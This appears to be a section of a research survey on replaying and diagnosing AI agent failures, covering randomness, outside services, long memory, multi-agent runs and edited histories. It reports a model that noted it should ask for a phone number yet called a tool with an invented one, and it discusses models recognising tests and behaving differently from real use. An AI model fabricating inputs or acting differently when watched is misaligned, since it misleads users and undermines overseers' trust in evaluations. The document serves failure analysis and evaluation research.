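The consistency tests described earlier can also reveal everyday mistakes. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, pairs of situations that differed in one condition. When the model had all the information it needed, it called the right tool 97% to 98% of the time. When a required value was missing, it noted the gap in its reasoning in 95% of cases but asked the user for the value in only 65%. In one case, it concluded that it should ask for the user's phone number and then called the tool with an invented one, an error that would have been missed by reading only its reasoning.

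### Random outputs and outside services

An investigator who runs a model on her own computers may be able to fix its random events, as in the simulators described earlier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that this may not be possible for models that a company runs on its own servers. Even setting a model to give its most likely output doesn't guarantee that a rerun will repeat the original. When Luan and colleagues did this for 536 failed runs, restarting a run from the beginning reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time. Restoring the run at the failed step raised this to 81%.

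Comparing failure rates across repeated replays accounts for randomness, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. If an agent fails disastrously once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs from the beginning to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one more failure. She can restart closer to the failure, where it is more likely to recur, but then she learns nothing about earlier decisions.

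Failures may also become harder to study as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, in 210 attempts at the shop's late-delivery tasks. Only three failures recurred in fresh attempts, and unchanged replays of those three succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so none was stable enough to use. With an agent like this, an investigator may find that a failure was largely due to chance, with no single step to correct.

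Outside services are harder to control than the model. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered the agent's request, but during the replay it refused because it had received too many requests. The investigator can return the recorded answer instead, as SymTrace does before the chosen step. But after the change, the agent may request something that is not in the log, and she then has to use the live service, which may have changed, or simulate it.

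Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by simulating the whole shop, so every tool gives the same answer to the same request. This makes the comparison reliable for the simulated shop. For an accident that involved a real bank, real websites and people answering emails, the verdict depends on how closely the simulation matches them, as it does in reconstructions of road crashes.

### Long memory and many agents

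Testing every step of a long run takes many replays. With 20 corrected and 20 unchanged replays at each of 66 steps, the investigator needs 2,640 replays for one failure. If the chance of success drops sharply at a single point, she can find that point faster with a binary search. She replays the run unchanged from the middle, uses the success rate to determine which half contains the drop, and repeats the process within that half. For 66 steps, this takes about six or seven starting points. The method fails when the chance of success declines gradually or the agent sometimes recovers.

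Long runs also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so many agents replace older parts of the conversation with a summary. A mistake may then result from what the summary left out. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Min and colleagues tested this at 590 points where an agent had shortened its history. They continued the run from each point three to five times with the new summary and the same number of times with a less condensed history. This isolates the effect of the summary, but they rebuilt the state by repeating the recorded steps and did not measure whether the result matched the original. Investigators also have to find and restore any notes that the agent saved in an earlier session.

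When several agents work at the same time, the order of their messages can affect the outcome. SymTrace records this order, so the run can be rebuilt up to the chosen step, but after that the agents may exchange messages in a different order by chance. *DoVer* (2025), which tests explanations of failures by changing a step and continuing the run, relies on checkpoints from which the whole system can resume. Adding checkpoints took considerable work in two systems, and systems whose agents act independently would need further tools.

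*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the Shapley values described earlier to combinations of steps, to handle mistakes that interact, such as two that are each enough to cause the failure. The method has passed tests only on artificial examples with known answers. Even 10 suspicious steps have 1,023 possible combinations, so an investigator can usually replay only a sample of them.

### Edited histories and recognised tests

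When an investigator changes a past message, she may create a history that the model would never have produced. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 runs with deliberately inserted errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found an obvious sign of this problem in one of the dataset's eight text-based systems, where the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error. A model could find the error by noticing where the reasoning ends, without understanding what went wrong.

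A model's response to a message also depends on who appears to have written it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models received the same false claim either as their own earlier thought or as something from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Changing the source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who inserts a correction as a user's message may therefore be measuring the effect of its apparent source.

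She can reduce these problems by keeping the apparent author the same and by adding a third set of replays with an edit of equal length but no useful content. She can also have the agent choose again at the same step, as *Causal Agent Replay* does, so that every alternative is one the agent could have produced. But if the agent almost never chooses the right action by itself, she will have no comparison.

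The rest of the history may also conflict with the edited part. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's past replies in a conversation and replays the user's later messages as recorded. This keeps the user's messages the same in both versions, but a real user might have answered the new reply differently. Similarly, if the investigator removes an agent's mistaken command from the conversation but leaves the damaged file in place, the agent finds damage with no cause in its history. To measure the full effect of the mistake, she also has to restore the file.

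Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. A replay can contain many clues, such as invented names, a clock that shows the wrong date or an email account that never receives a reply. If the clues are the same in both sets of replays, the difference between the sets fairly measures the effect of the change under test conditions, but the result may not hold outside the test. If the change itself adds a clue, the comparison is unreliable even under test conditions. For example, an instruction that shutdown outranks everything else may reveal what the experimenters are looking for.

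The investigator can start from records of real use and remove any clues she notices that the run is a test. She can also run replays that differ only in these clues, to see whether they affect the agent's behaviour. If they do, the test results can't be applied directly to the accident. If they don't, the model may still be responding to a clue she left in every version, possibly without mentioning a test in its reasoning.
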